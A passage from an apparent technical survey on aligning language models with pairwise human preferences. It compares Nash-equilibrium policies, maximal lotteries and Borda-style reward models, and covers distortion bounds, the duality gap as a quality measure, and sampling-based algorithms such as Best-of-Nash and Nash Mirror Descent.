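Now B has the highest win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, 63% compared with 50% for the Nash policy, because it beats C and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ returns C most of the time. B is therefore the right choice for beating $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but 80% of people prefer A to B, so B is the worst of the three if the goal is to avoid giving people an answer that most of them would swap for another available one.

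The Borda score matters here because reward models reproduce its ranking. A theorem in the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, covers a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data and a free reward for each response. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big],$$

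where $z$ comes from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so ranking by reward and ranking by Borda score are the same thing. This is why the fitted rewards for the cycle put A first in one dataset and C first in another. It also means that Best-of-N with such a reward model returns the sampled response with the highest Borda score.

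Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the running example, each of the three responses wins one contest, so they all tie.

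### Maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, arrived at the Nash policy long before language models existed. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average.

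The usual definition uses margins, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. When everyone has a strict preference, the margin is $2P(y \succ y') - 1$. Doubling every payoff and subtracting one doesn't change which policies are best against a given opponent, so the two games have the same equilibria. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) gives the same explanation in a footnote. If some people are indifferent, Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result still holds as long as those people choose at random. It would not hold if they habitually chose the first answer shown.

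This connection gives the Nash policy several known properties, including indifference to duplicates. If the candidate set contains three copies of C, then under equal weighting B's Borda score rises to 0.56 and A's falls to 0.50, so the Borda rule switches from A to B. The Nash policy keeps 1/3 on A and 1/6 on B, and divides C's half among the copies in any way. C's total also stays at half when its versions do equally well against A and B but not against each other. If one of two such versions beats the other 60% of the time, it gets all of C's half. Halpern and colleagues argue that such near-duplicates are especially common in generated text, because a model tends to express a few distinct answers in many wordings.

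Adding a losing alternative can also change the Borda winner. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But red gets 7 pairwise votes in total, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score. Without green, blue wins. The maximal lottery selects blue with or without green.

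One experiment compared reward-based training with a self-play method aimed at the Nash policy. Both were used to fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated votes. Reward-based training put nearly all the probability on red when green was an option and on blue when it was not. Self-play chose blue in both cases. When preferences formed a symmetric cycle, self-play returned each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model settled on green. These results confirm that the two targets differ as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about which target is easier to reach, because the self-play runs took their preference percentages directly from the simulated votes, while the other runs had to learn a reward model.

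Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives, no deterministic voting procedure can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and have no dictator. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that extends such requirements to preferences over lotteries. Under some technical assumptions, exactly one procedure satisfies them, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. The assumptions restrict how people may rank lotteries, which allows the procedure to avoid Arrow's impossibility without contradicting his theorem.

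### Random output

A lottery gives different people different answers for no reason connected with them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) objects that this randomness is undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In the running example, two draws from the Nash policy differ 61% of the time, and one user in six receives B, even though 80% of people prefer A to B.

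Part of the reply is that language models usually sample their answers anyway, and that the equilibrium is random only when no response beats all the others. When preferences form a cycle, always giving the same answer also lowers the guaranteed win rate from 50% to 40%, even with the best fixed choice, A. A developer could draw one answer per prompt and give it to everyone, but then the 50% guarantee would hold only on average over that draw. For a medical or legal question, consistency may well be worth the loss of ten percentage points. The preference game can't be used to decide whether it is, because its payoffs don't include consistency.

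### Majorities and minorities

If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the Nash policy always returns that response, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the Nash policy is optimal when the user sees one response, but they criticize this collapse onto the majority's choice, which also makes additional samples redundant.

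When a policy returns one response per prompt, some collapse is unavoidable if it must guarantee a win rate of exactly one half. A slightly weaker guarantee allows much more variety. Suppose there are two responses, with 51% of people preferring the first, and a policy returns them 51% and 49% of the time. Its worst-case opponent always returns the first response, and the policy still wins 49.5% of comparisons. It therefore serves both groups while lowering the guarantee by half a percentage point. With an 80–20 split, the same proportional rule guarantees 44%, so accommodating the minority lowers the guarantee more when the majority is large. The exact equilibrium returns the majority's choice every time in both cases.

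### Strength of preference

A pairwise majority reflects how many people prefer each response, but not how strongly. If 51% of people slightly prefer one response and 49% strongly prefer another, the Nash policy returns the first, even if the second would do more good overall.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility this can lose. In their model, each user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(y')))$. Users may have entirely different utilities. The parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably choices follow utilities. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion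 of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable average utility.

With unlimited comparisons, the Nash policy's distortion is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. The Nash policy therefore secures at least 39% of the best achievable average utility. The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For utilities between 0 and 1,

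$$\sigma(\beta(u - u')) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,(L u - \ell u'), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2}{\beta}.$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero. The right side is therefore also at least zero, so $L$ times the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the highest possible average utility. The ratio $L/\ell$ is the distortion above.

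If each user supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee less distortion when there are many responses. Suppose, at $\beta = 5$, that 9.2% of users value a special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 90.8% value the special response at 0 and every other at 0.04. The small group's reliable choices balance the large group's nearly random ones, so every comparison comes out 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.092, against 0.036 for the rest, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. The comparisons themselves lack information about strength of preference, so a developer who needs it has to collect other data, such as ratings or several linked comparisons from each user.

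Borda's distortion always exceeds the Nash policy's when there are at least three responses, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about twice as high. Gölz and colleagues bound Borda's distortion above by the square of the Nash figure, or 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. Requiring the policy to stay within a given KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ widens the difference. The Nash bound is unchanged, but the distortion of reward-based fine-tuning can grow exponentially in $\beta$ if the comparisons come from a very different distribution than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself.

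These figures depend on the assumption that people choose less reliably when they care less. Otherwise, comparisons would carry no information about strength of preference. In the classical theory, where people always choose the response they like better, the distortion of even a randomized rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives.

### Stackelberg learning from human feedback

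Pásztor and colleagues avoid the need for a randomized policy by using a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. The leader returns a response, and the follower sees it before returning another. The leader tries to choose a response that is hard for the follower to beat. Because the follower sees the actual response, the leader gains nothing from randomizing, and without regularization a deterministic solution always exists.

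In the running example, the leader returns A, whose worst result is 40%, and the follower responds with C. Given C, the follower would return B, and given B it would return A. A majority prefers each revision to the response it replaces, but the third revision leads back to A. Refinement therefore doesn't resolve the cycle, but it helps a user who can stop at a favourite. With three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle, two draws from the Nash policy include a given user's first choice 56% of the time. A leader's response and one refinement include it 67% of the time, and adding a second refinement raises this to 100%.

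To test this, Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to play both roles. In the follower's role, the model receives its first answer and an instruction to improve it. A preference model fitted to human annotations gave these win rates:

| Opponent | Leader's win rate | Follower's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| Reward-based fine-tuning | 61.3% | 65.6% |
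| Nash-based fine-tuning | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Its own leader | – | 60.5% |

The leader is no better than the Nash-trained model, so the gain comes from the second answer, which requires generating twice. Asking a model to improve an answer is not enough without training it to do so. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons. The trained follower also improved the other models' answers, and its revisions of the Nash-trained model's answers won 60% of comparisons with the originals.

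In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won more comparisons than the leader but was worse at following instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, the length-corrected win rate was 8.8% for the starting model, 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the leader scored 71.7% and the follower 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be responsible, since the starting model's score also fell when it acted as follower.

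The method changes the model's parameters, so it is not inference-time alignment in the sense used here. However, a trained follower can still revise text from a model whose parameters are inaccessible, and it needs no comparator at inference time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a method that assigns the two roles differently, with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower.

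### Equilibria regularized toward the reference policy

Many Nash-based fine-tuning methods solve a modified game, which charges each player for departing from the reference policy:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because a preference model may be accurate only near the policy that generated its training data, and because developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. They also prove that the modified game has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi_\tau$, whereas the original can have several.

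That equilibrium satisfies $\pi_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_\tau)/\tau}$. For the running example with a reference policy of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, solving this numerically gives:

| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Strongest challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | B, wins 63% |
| 0.1 | 13.1% | 25.7% | 61.2% | B, wins 58% |
| 0.01 | 31.4% | 19.4% | 49.2% | A, wins 51% |
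| 0 (exact) | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | none wins more than 50% |

Liu and colleagues stress that a regularized equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of one half. What remains follows from the modified payoff, which is at least one half at equilibrium:

$$P(\pi_\tau \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

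So $\pi_\tau$ still wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than it is. The guarantee can disappear against a policy that always returns one rare response. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces that response once in a million samples, the policy's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 13.8, and the bound is uninformative at $\tau = 0.1$. This matters less if the comparator is unreliable on rare responses, because a guarantee based on $\hat P$ would then mean little for them anyway.

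COMAL, the fine-tuning method of Liu and colleagues, solves a series of regularized games to reach the exact equilibrium, using each solution as the reference policy for the next game. If some exact equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce, the policies converge to an exact equilibrium, and their KL divergence from it never increases. In the 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report win rates above 60.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and above 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B against every method they compared. The equilibrium guarantee is broader than these comparisons because it concerns every possible opponent.

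Hosseini and colleagues also aim for the exact equilibrium over all possible responses to a prompt. Its definition does not involve the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it may assign probability to responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never produces.

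## The duality gap as the measure of quality

A method that samples a few dozen responses and relies on an imperfect comparator will rarely reach the exact equilibrium, so judging it requires a measure of how far it misses. Hosseini and colleagues use the duality gap, which is also the measure in work on Nash-based fine-tuning such as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*:

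$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P^*(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P^*(\pi \succ \pi_2).$$

The first term is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against $\pi$. The second is the lowest win rate $\pi$ achieves against any opponent. For a Nash policy, both equal one half, so the gap is zero.

### One challenger is enough

The second term equals one minus the first, because $P^*(\pi \succ \pi_2) = 1 - P^*(\pi_2 \succ \pi)$ and so the opponent that minimizes $\pi$'s win rate also has the highest win rate against $\pi$. The gap is therefore one less than twice the first term.

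As before, it is enough to test single responses as challengers, because a mixture's win rate is an average of theirs. So

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = 2 \max_{y} P^*(y \succ \pi) - 1.$$

Any policy ties with itself, so the maximum is at least one half and the gap is never negative. The gap is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if there is a response that everyone prefers to everything $\pi$ returns. The gap is zero exactly when no response wins more than half the time against $\pi$, which is the definition of a Nash policy. A gap of 0.1 means that the strongest challenger wins 55% of comparisons with $\pi$, so $\pi$ wins at least 45% against any challenger.

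These are the values for the running example, in which 80% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The last column gives the win rate against the earlier reference policy, which returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Policy | Strongest challenger | Duality gap | Win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | C, wins 60% | 0.20 | 45% |
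| always B | A, wins 80% | 0.60 | 63% |
| always C | B, wins 70% | 0.40 | 49% |
| one third each | A, wins 57% | 0.13 | 52% |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself | B, wins 63% | 0.26 | 50% |
| Nash policy | none wins more than 50% | 0 | 50% |

The three deterministic policies have an average gap of 0.40, but an equal mixture of them has a gap of only 0.13. Each deterministic policy has a different strongest challenger, and no single response can exploit all three at once.

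Game theorists call the duality gap exploitability, and published values are not always on the same scale. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, add up what each of the two players could gain by switching strategy. This sum equals the duality gap if the payoff is the win rate minus one half. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages over the players instead, which gives half as much.

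*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, measure the gap in the regularized game described earlier and allow only challengers from a given class. The two terms still mirror each other, but the strongest challenger is now usually a mixture, because always returning one rare response incurs a large penalty. A zero gap in this game is also a weaker result than a zero plain duality gap, since the regularized equilibrium at $\tau = 0.1$ in the previous section has a regularized gap of zero but a plain duality gap of about 0.17.

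### Win rate against a fixed opponent

The last two columns of the table rank the policies very differently. Always returning B is the best choice for beating $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it also has the largest gap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes the same problem in game-playing programs, where testing against fixed baselines can reward an agent that exploits the baselines' particular flaws but remains easy to beat.

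Sriraman and Block extend their results on win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to other fixed opponents, such as the strong model that supplies the baseline answers in AlpacaEval. In their setting, the response with the higher underlying reward wins every comparison, so always returning the highest-reward response is the best policy against any opponent. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves the corresponding result for Bradley–Terry preferences. Under general preferences, however, the best policy depends on the opponent.

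The choice of opponent matters even without full cycles. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of 20 models changed with the baseline model, although the models' average win rates contained no cycle. Ranking the models by a round-robin tournament instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, so a single baseline seems adequate for a rough ranking of whole models. It is less safe for choosing among responses to one prompt, because the same judge did produce cycles there.

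Zhang and Ranganath also give an argument that counts against the duality gap. They place two requirements on any evaluation of a model from preference data. When the model and its opponent each have only one response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. The score of a mixture must also be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each occurs. They prove that only a win rate against a chosen opponent satisfies both, up to an increasing transformation of each preference probability. The duality gap fails the second requirement because the opponent changes with the policy. The equal mixture, for example, has a gap of 0.13, while its components' gaps average 0.40. Using the gap therefore means choosing to prepare for the worst opponent instead of a typical one, a choice that cannot be derived from preference data.

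### Expected reward

Huang and colleagues measure regret, the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the policy under test. This needs a numerical reward, and no reward fits the running example. When preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model, both measures apply. The strongest challenger is then always the response with the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, and the gap becomes

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,2\sigma\big(r_{\max} - r(y)\big) - 1\,\big].$$

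A response that falls short of the best by 0.5 contributes 0.24 to this average, and one that falls short by 10 contributes almost exactly 1. Making a response even worse barely changes the gap, whereas regret keeps growing.

Regret and the duality gap can therefore disagree even when a true reward exists. Suppose one policy always returns a response whose reward is 0.5 below that of the best response. Another returns the best response 90% of the time and one whose reward is 10 lower the rest of the time. Compared with always returning the best response, the first policy has a regret of 0.5 and a gap of 0.24, and the second has a regret of 1 and a gap of 0.10. If the very bad response is dangerous medical advice, regret gives the more sensible ranking.

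However, comparisons may not provide enough information to control regret. Sriraman and Block prove that when the error measure records only which of two responses has the higher reward, no bound on that measure implies a general bound on expected-reward regret. Preference probabilities contain more information than outcomes alone, but they barely distinguish between large reward differences, because reward shortfalls of 10 and 20 both give probabilities extremely close to 1.

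### Which gap a method can compute

The definition uses people's true preferences $P^*$ and allows any possible response as the challenger, but a sampling method has only the comparator $\hat P$ and its $N$ samples.

| Possible challengers | Gap under $\hat P$ | Gap under $P^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| the $N$ samples | the method can compute it | estimating it takes human judgments |
| all responses | testing more challengers gives lower bounds | only theory can bound it from above |

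The top-left entry is easy to calculate. Each sampled response has an average estimated win probability against the others, weighted by how often the policy returns them. The entry is twice the highest of these averages, minus one. It is always zero for a method that solves the sampled game exactly, so for such a method it shows only that the solver worked.

The full gap can still be large. If a sample contains B and C but not A, the equilibrium of the sampled game always returns B. Its sampled gap is zero, but its full gap is 0.60 because A, which beats B, is missing from the sample. With the reference policy above, ten draws contain no A about 35% of the time.

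Algorithms for large games have a similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues study algorithms that start with a few strategies and repeatedly use a separate routine to find the best reply in the full set and add it. Their main theorem still bounds exploitability only within the strategies found so far. Inference-time alignment has no such routine, because the routine would have to search all possible texts for the one that people most prefer to the policy's responses.

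A developer can look for challengers by drawing fresh responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If none of 1,000 new draws beats the policy by more than some margin under $\hat P$, then with 95% confidence such responses make up less than about 0.3% of what $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces. This doesn't bound the gap, because the gap is a maximum over all challengers, including those that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces only once in a million draws.

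Rare challengers are also a problem in fine-tuning. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which an existing iterative method fails unless it draws a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By their bound, at $\beta = 0.01$, even if the method drew about 1.8 billion samples, there is at least a 90% probability that its regularized gap would never fall below a fixed constant.

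### Errors in the comparator

If $\hat P$ estimates every challenger's win rate against $\pi$ to within $\delta$, the gaps under $\hat P$ and $P^*$ differ by at most $2\delta$. The equal mixture from the winner-only comparator in the previous section has a gap of zero under $\hat P$ and 0.13 under $P^*$.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, warn that a policy can look optimal because of margins too slim to distinguish from noise, so that a small change in preferences reverses the ranking. Such a reversal may change the duality gap only slightly. Suppose a response appears to beat every alternative by 51 to 49 but actually loses to one of them by 49 to 51. A policy that always returns this response has a gap of only 0.02.

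A large error on one pair is more serious. Ahmed and colleagues allow for this by considering every set of preferences whose KL divergence from the estimate, summed over pairs, is within a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.1, one estimated tie can become a 72–28 loss in the worst case. A policy that always returns the losing response then has a gap of 0.44. If it returns that response only half the time, and its other response still ties with the winning response, the gap is 0.22.

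Their method trains a policy for the worst combination of opponent and preferences, with penalties for moving away from the reference policy. In summarization tests, outside language-model judges preferred it to the Nash-based method of Munos and colleagues in five of six configurations. Someone still has to choose how much error to allow, and a sampling method usually has no human data on the given prompt to estimate this from.

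Collecting human judgments would help, but the maximum is hard to estimate. Suppose 64 challengers each truly tie with the policy, and 100 people compare each one with it. The standard error is 5 percentage points per challenger, so the highest observed win rate among the 64 will be about 62%. The estimated gap would then be about 0.24, although the true gap is zero. Testing the apparent winner again with new judges removes this bias, but may miss a stronger challenger that was unlucky in the first test.

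### Averaging over samples

A sampling method returns different responses when it draws different samples. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy it uses after drawing the set $S$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the average of $\pi_S$ over all possible draws. A user who submits a prompt receives a response from $\bar\pi$. Hosseini and colleagues use the following inequality at the end of their first proof:

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\bar\pi) = 2\max_y \mathbb{E}_S\big[P^*(y \succ \pi_S)\big] - 1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[2\max_y P^*(y \succ \pi_S) - 1\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi_S)\big].$$

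On the left, the challenger must choose one response before the method draws its samples. On the right, it can choose a new response for each sample, which can only help it. An upper bound on the average gap over samples is therefore also an upper bound on the gap of the whole procedure.

The two sides can differ considerably. With $N = 1$, the method returns its only sample, so the overall policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has a gap of 0.26. The gaps of the three deterministic policies, weighted by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, average 0.40. The left side is relevant if the method draws new samples for every user. If a developer stores one set of samples per prompt and reuses it for everyone, users face $\pi_S$, so the relevant gap is that of $\pi_S$ rather than that of the policy averaged over possible samples.

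Selecting from only a few responses can even increase the gap. With $N = 2$, solving the sampled game means returning whichever of the two responses most people prefer. The procedure returns A 3% of the time, B 17% and C 80%. C is as common as before, but A, the only response that beats B, has almost disappeared. B now wins 65% of comparisons against the procedure's output, and the gap rises from 0.26 to 0.30.

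### What the gap leaves out

A deployed assistant usually gives its answer without a rival answer beside it, and no opponent studies its policy to find the response that beats it most often. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* interprets the Nash policy as one that resists exploitation by competing policies, but this resistance is valuable only if something might exploit the policy. Zhang and Ranganath also question the competitive framing, remarking that "aligning to preferences is not inherently a constant sum endeavor".

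In less adversarial terms, a small gap means that there is no single alternative that a large majority would have preferred. This is a reasonable goal when nobody knows which alternatives users will see, for example because they can ask several assistants the same question.

But the strongest challenger may be a response that the model cannot produce. If an expert's answer would beat everything the model can write at least 95% of the time, every selection rule has a gap of at least 0.9. A good rule and a poor one would then have almost the same gap, even if users strongly preferred the good one's responses. Limiting the challengers to responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces reasonably often would separate the two rules, but the guarantee would no longer cover other responses.

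When the opponent is known, comparing a policy with it directly is more informative than the duality gap, because a policy with a gap of zero may only tie with that opponent. In their experiments, Hosseini and colleagues report win rates against a reference answer, which do not measure the size of the gap.

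## Computing an equilibrium over sampled responses

Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so no algorithm can solve the full preference game directly. Hosseini and colleagues solve a smaller game, in which both players may use only $N$ responses sampled from the reference policy. Their two algorithms, Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent, make the same queries to the comparator and differ only in how they turn the results into a policy.

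### Best-of-Nash

1. Draw $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Query $\hat P(y_i \succ y_j)$ for every pair with $i < j$. Set the opposite entry to one minus the answer and the diagonal to one half.
3. Find the equilibrium weights $\pi$ of this matrix.
4. Return one response, drawn at random with those weights.

Step 3 is a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints:

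$$\max_{\pi,\, v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi(y_j)\, \hat P(y_j \succ y_i) \ge v \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi(y_j) = 1, \quad \pi \ge 0.$$

Each sampled challenger $y_i$ contributes one constraint, and $v$ is the policy's lowest win rate against any of them. If the sample consists of A, B and C from the running example, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the constraints for the three challengers are

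$$0.5a + 0.2b + 0.6c \ge v, \qquad 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.3c \ge v, \qquad 0.4a + 0.7b + 0.5c \ge v.$$

The solution is the Nash policy found earlier, $a = 1/3$, $b = 1/6$ and $c = 1/2$. Since the best $v$ is always one half, a lower value means the solver stopped early.

The number of times a response appears in the sample does not affect its total weight, so Best-of-Nash uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only to determine which responses enter the game.

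### Nash Mirror Descent

The second algorithm approaches an equilibrium through many small adjustments. It keeps two policies over the $N$ samples, $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$, and starts both at equal weights. In each round it computes every response's win rate against $\pi_t$,

$$\hat r_t(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_t(y_j)\, \hat P(y \succ y_j),$$

and then updates both policies:

$$\pi'_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\, e^{\hat r_t(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_{t+1}(y)\, e^{\hat r_t(y)/\beta}.$$

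The symbol $\propto$ means the algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs the average $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$, and the user receives one response drawn from it.

Each update exactly maximizes the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy being updated, so a larger $\beta$ means smaller steps. Every round's win rates count once in $\pi'$, but the latest round's count twice in $\pi$, as a guess that the next round's will be similar. Hosseini and colleagues adapted this "optimistic" update from Rakhlin and Sridharan's work on zero-sum games.

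In the running example, all three weights start at 1/3. Against that mixture, A wins $(0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 56.7\%$ of comparisons, and B and C win 46.7% each. A's win rate is 0.1 higher, so with $\beta = 2$ the first update multiplies A's weight by $e^{0.05} \approx 1.051$ relative to the others. This gives $\pi'_2$ = (34.5%, 32.8%, 32.8%). The second update applies the same factor again, which gives $\pi_2$ = (35.6%, 32.2%, 32.2%).

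| Round | Weights in $\pi_t$ (A, B, C) | Win rates against $\pi_t$ (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 56.7%, 46.7%, 46.7% |
| 2 | 35.6%, 32.2%, 32.2% | 56.4%, 45.8%, 47.1% |
| 3 | 36.7%, 31.4%, 31.8% | 56.2%, 45.3%, 47.4% |
| 27 | 53.4%, 12.0%, 34.7% | 50.1%, 40.9%, 52.9% |

A gains weight while B is common. As A's weight grows, C does better because it beats A, and by round 27 C is the strongest challenger. The average over the 27 rounds is (46%, 22%, 32%), which is still far from the equilibrium weights of (33%, 17%, 50%). Even so, the average is nearly unbeatable, because no response wins more than 53.4% of comparisons with it.

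### How many rounds are enough

The analysis follows a running total. Take any sampled response $y$ and add up, over the rounds, how far its win rate against $\pi_t$ exceeds one half. Hosseini and colleagues bound this total by

$$\beta \log N + \frac{1}{\beta} + \Big(\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{\beta}{4}\Big) \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \pi_t - \pi_{t-1} \rVert_1^2,$$

where the logarithm is natural and the last sum measures how much the policy moves from round to round. At $\beta = 2$ its coefficient is zero, which leaves $2 \log N + 1/2$ however long the algorithm runs. A response's win rate against the average policy is the average of its win rates against the individual policies. Dividing by $T$ therefore shows that it exceeds one half by at most

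$$\frac{2 \log N + 1/2}{T}.$$

For $N = 64$ the numerator is 8.8, so 89 rounds guarantee that no sampled response has a win rate above 60% under $\hat P$. This corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1 in win rate, or 0.2 in the duality gap of the sampled game. An accuracy of 0.01 in win rate takes 882 rounds.

The main experiments used $\beta = 1$, which this proof doesn't cover, but a slightly tighter bound would extend the proof to that case. The proof bounds the change in a response's win rate by the full distance $\lVert \pi_t - \pi_{t-1} \rVert_1$. Because preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the changes in weight sum to zero, the win rate can change by at most half that distance. With this bound, the coefficient of the last sum becomes $1/(4\beta) - \beta/4$, which is zero at $\beta = 1$, and the 89 rounds fall to 52.

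An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse, though. Suppose one of 64 samples beats each of the others 60% of the time and the others tie among themselves. Best-of-Nash always returns that sample. Nash Mirror Descent with $\beta = 2$ gives it an average weight of about 19% over 89 rounds, because its weight starts at 1/64 and grows by about 5% per round relative to the rest. After 882 rounds, the average is about 91%.

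The number of rounds in the theorem depends on the oracle error and the universal coverage, which a developer does not know. The developer can instead track the running totals and stop when the largest one, divided by the number of rounds so far, is small enough. This ratio equals the amount by which the strongest sampled challenger's win rate against the current average exceeds one half.

### What the two algorithms cost

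| $N$ | Comparisons, every pair once | Every pair in both orders | Knockout tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 15 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 63 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 16,256 | 127 |

Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent both query the preference between every pair of the $N$ sampled responses. Best-of-Nash then solves a linear program, which takes $O(N^{3.5} \log(1/\text{accuracy}))$ time with a standard interior-point solver, while each round of Nash Mirror Descent takes $O(N^2)$. In measurements by Hosseini and colleagues, the time after the queries rose quickly with $N$ for Best-of-Nash and stayed almost flat for Nash Mirror Descent.

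Ignoring hidden constants, $N^{3.5}$ is about 2.1 million steps at $N = 64$, while 89 rounds of $N^2$ steps total about 0.36 million. With 882 rounds, the total rises to 3.6 million, so the iterative method takes fewer steps only if a coarse solution is acceptable.

Either figure is tiny compared with the computation needed for the comparisons. A comparator with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 trillion arithmetic operations to process 1,000 tokens, and it has to do this 2,016 times. A developer who wants to save computation should therefore reduce the number of comparisons.

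### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament pairs the responses at random, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one remains. Every comparison eliminates one response, so $N$ responses take $N - 1$ comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains a comparator to reason before choosing a winner, uses a knockout when only the best response matters. When every response needs a score, it compares all pairs and converts the results to Elo ratings. This computes the full preference matrix but reduces it to one number per response, which discards any cyclic preferences.

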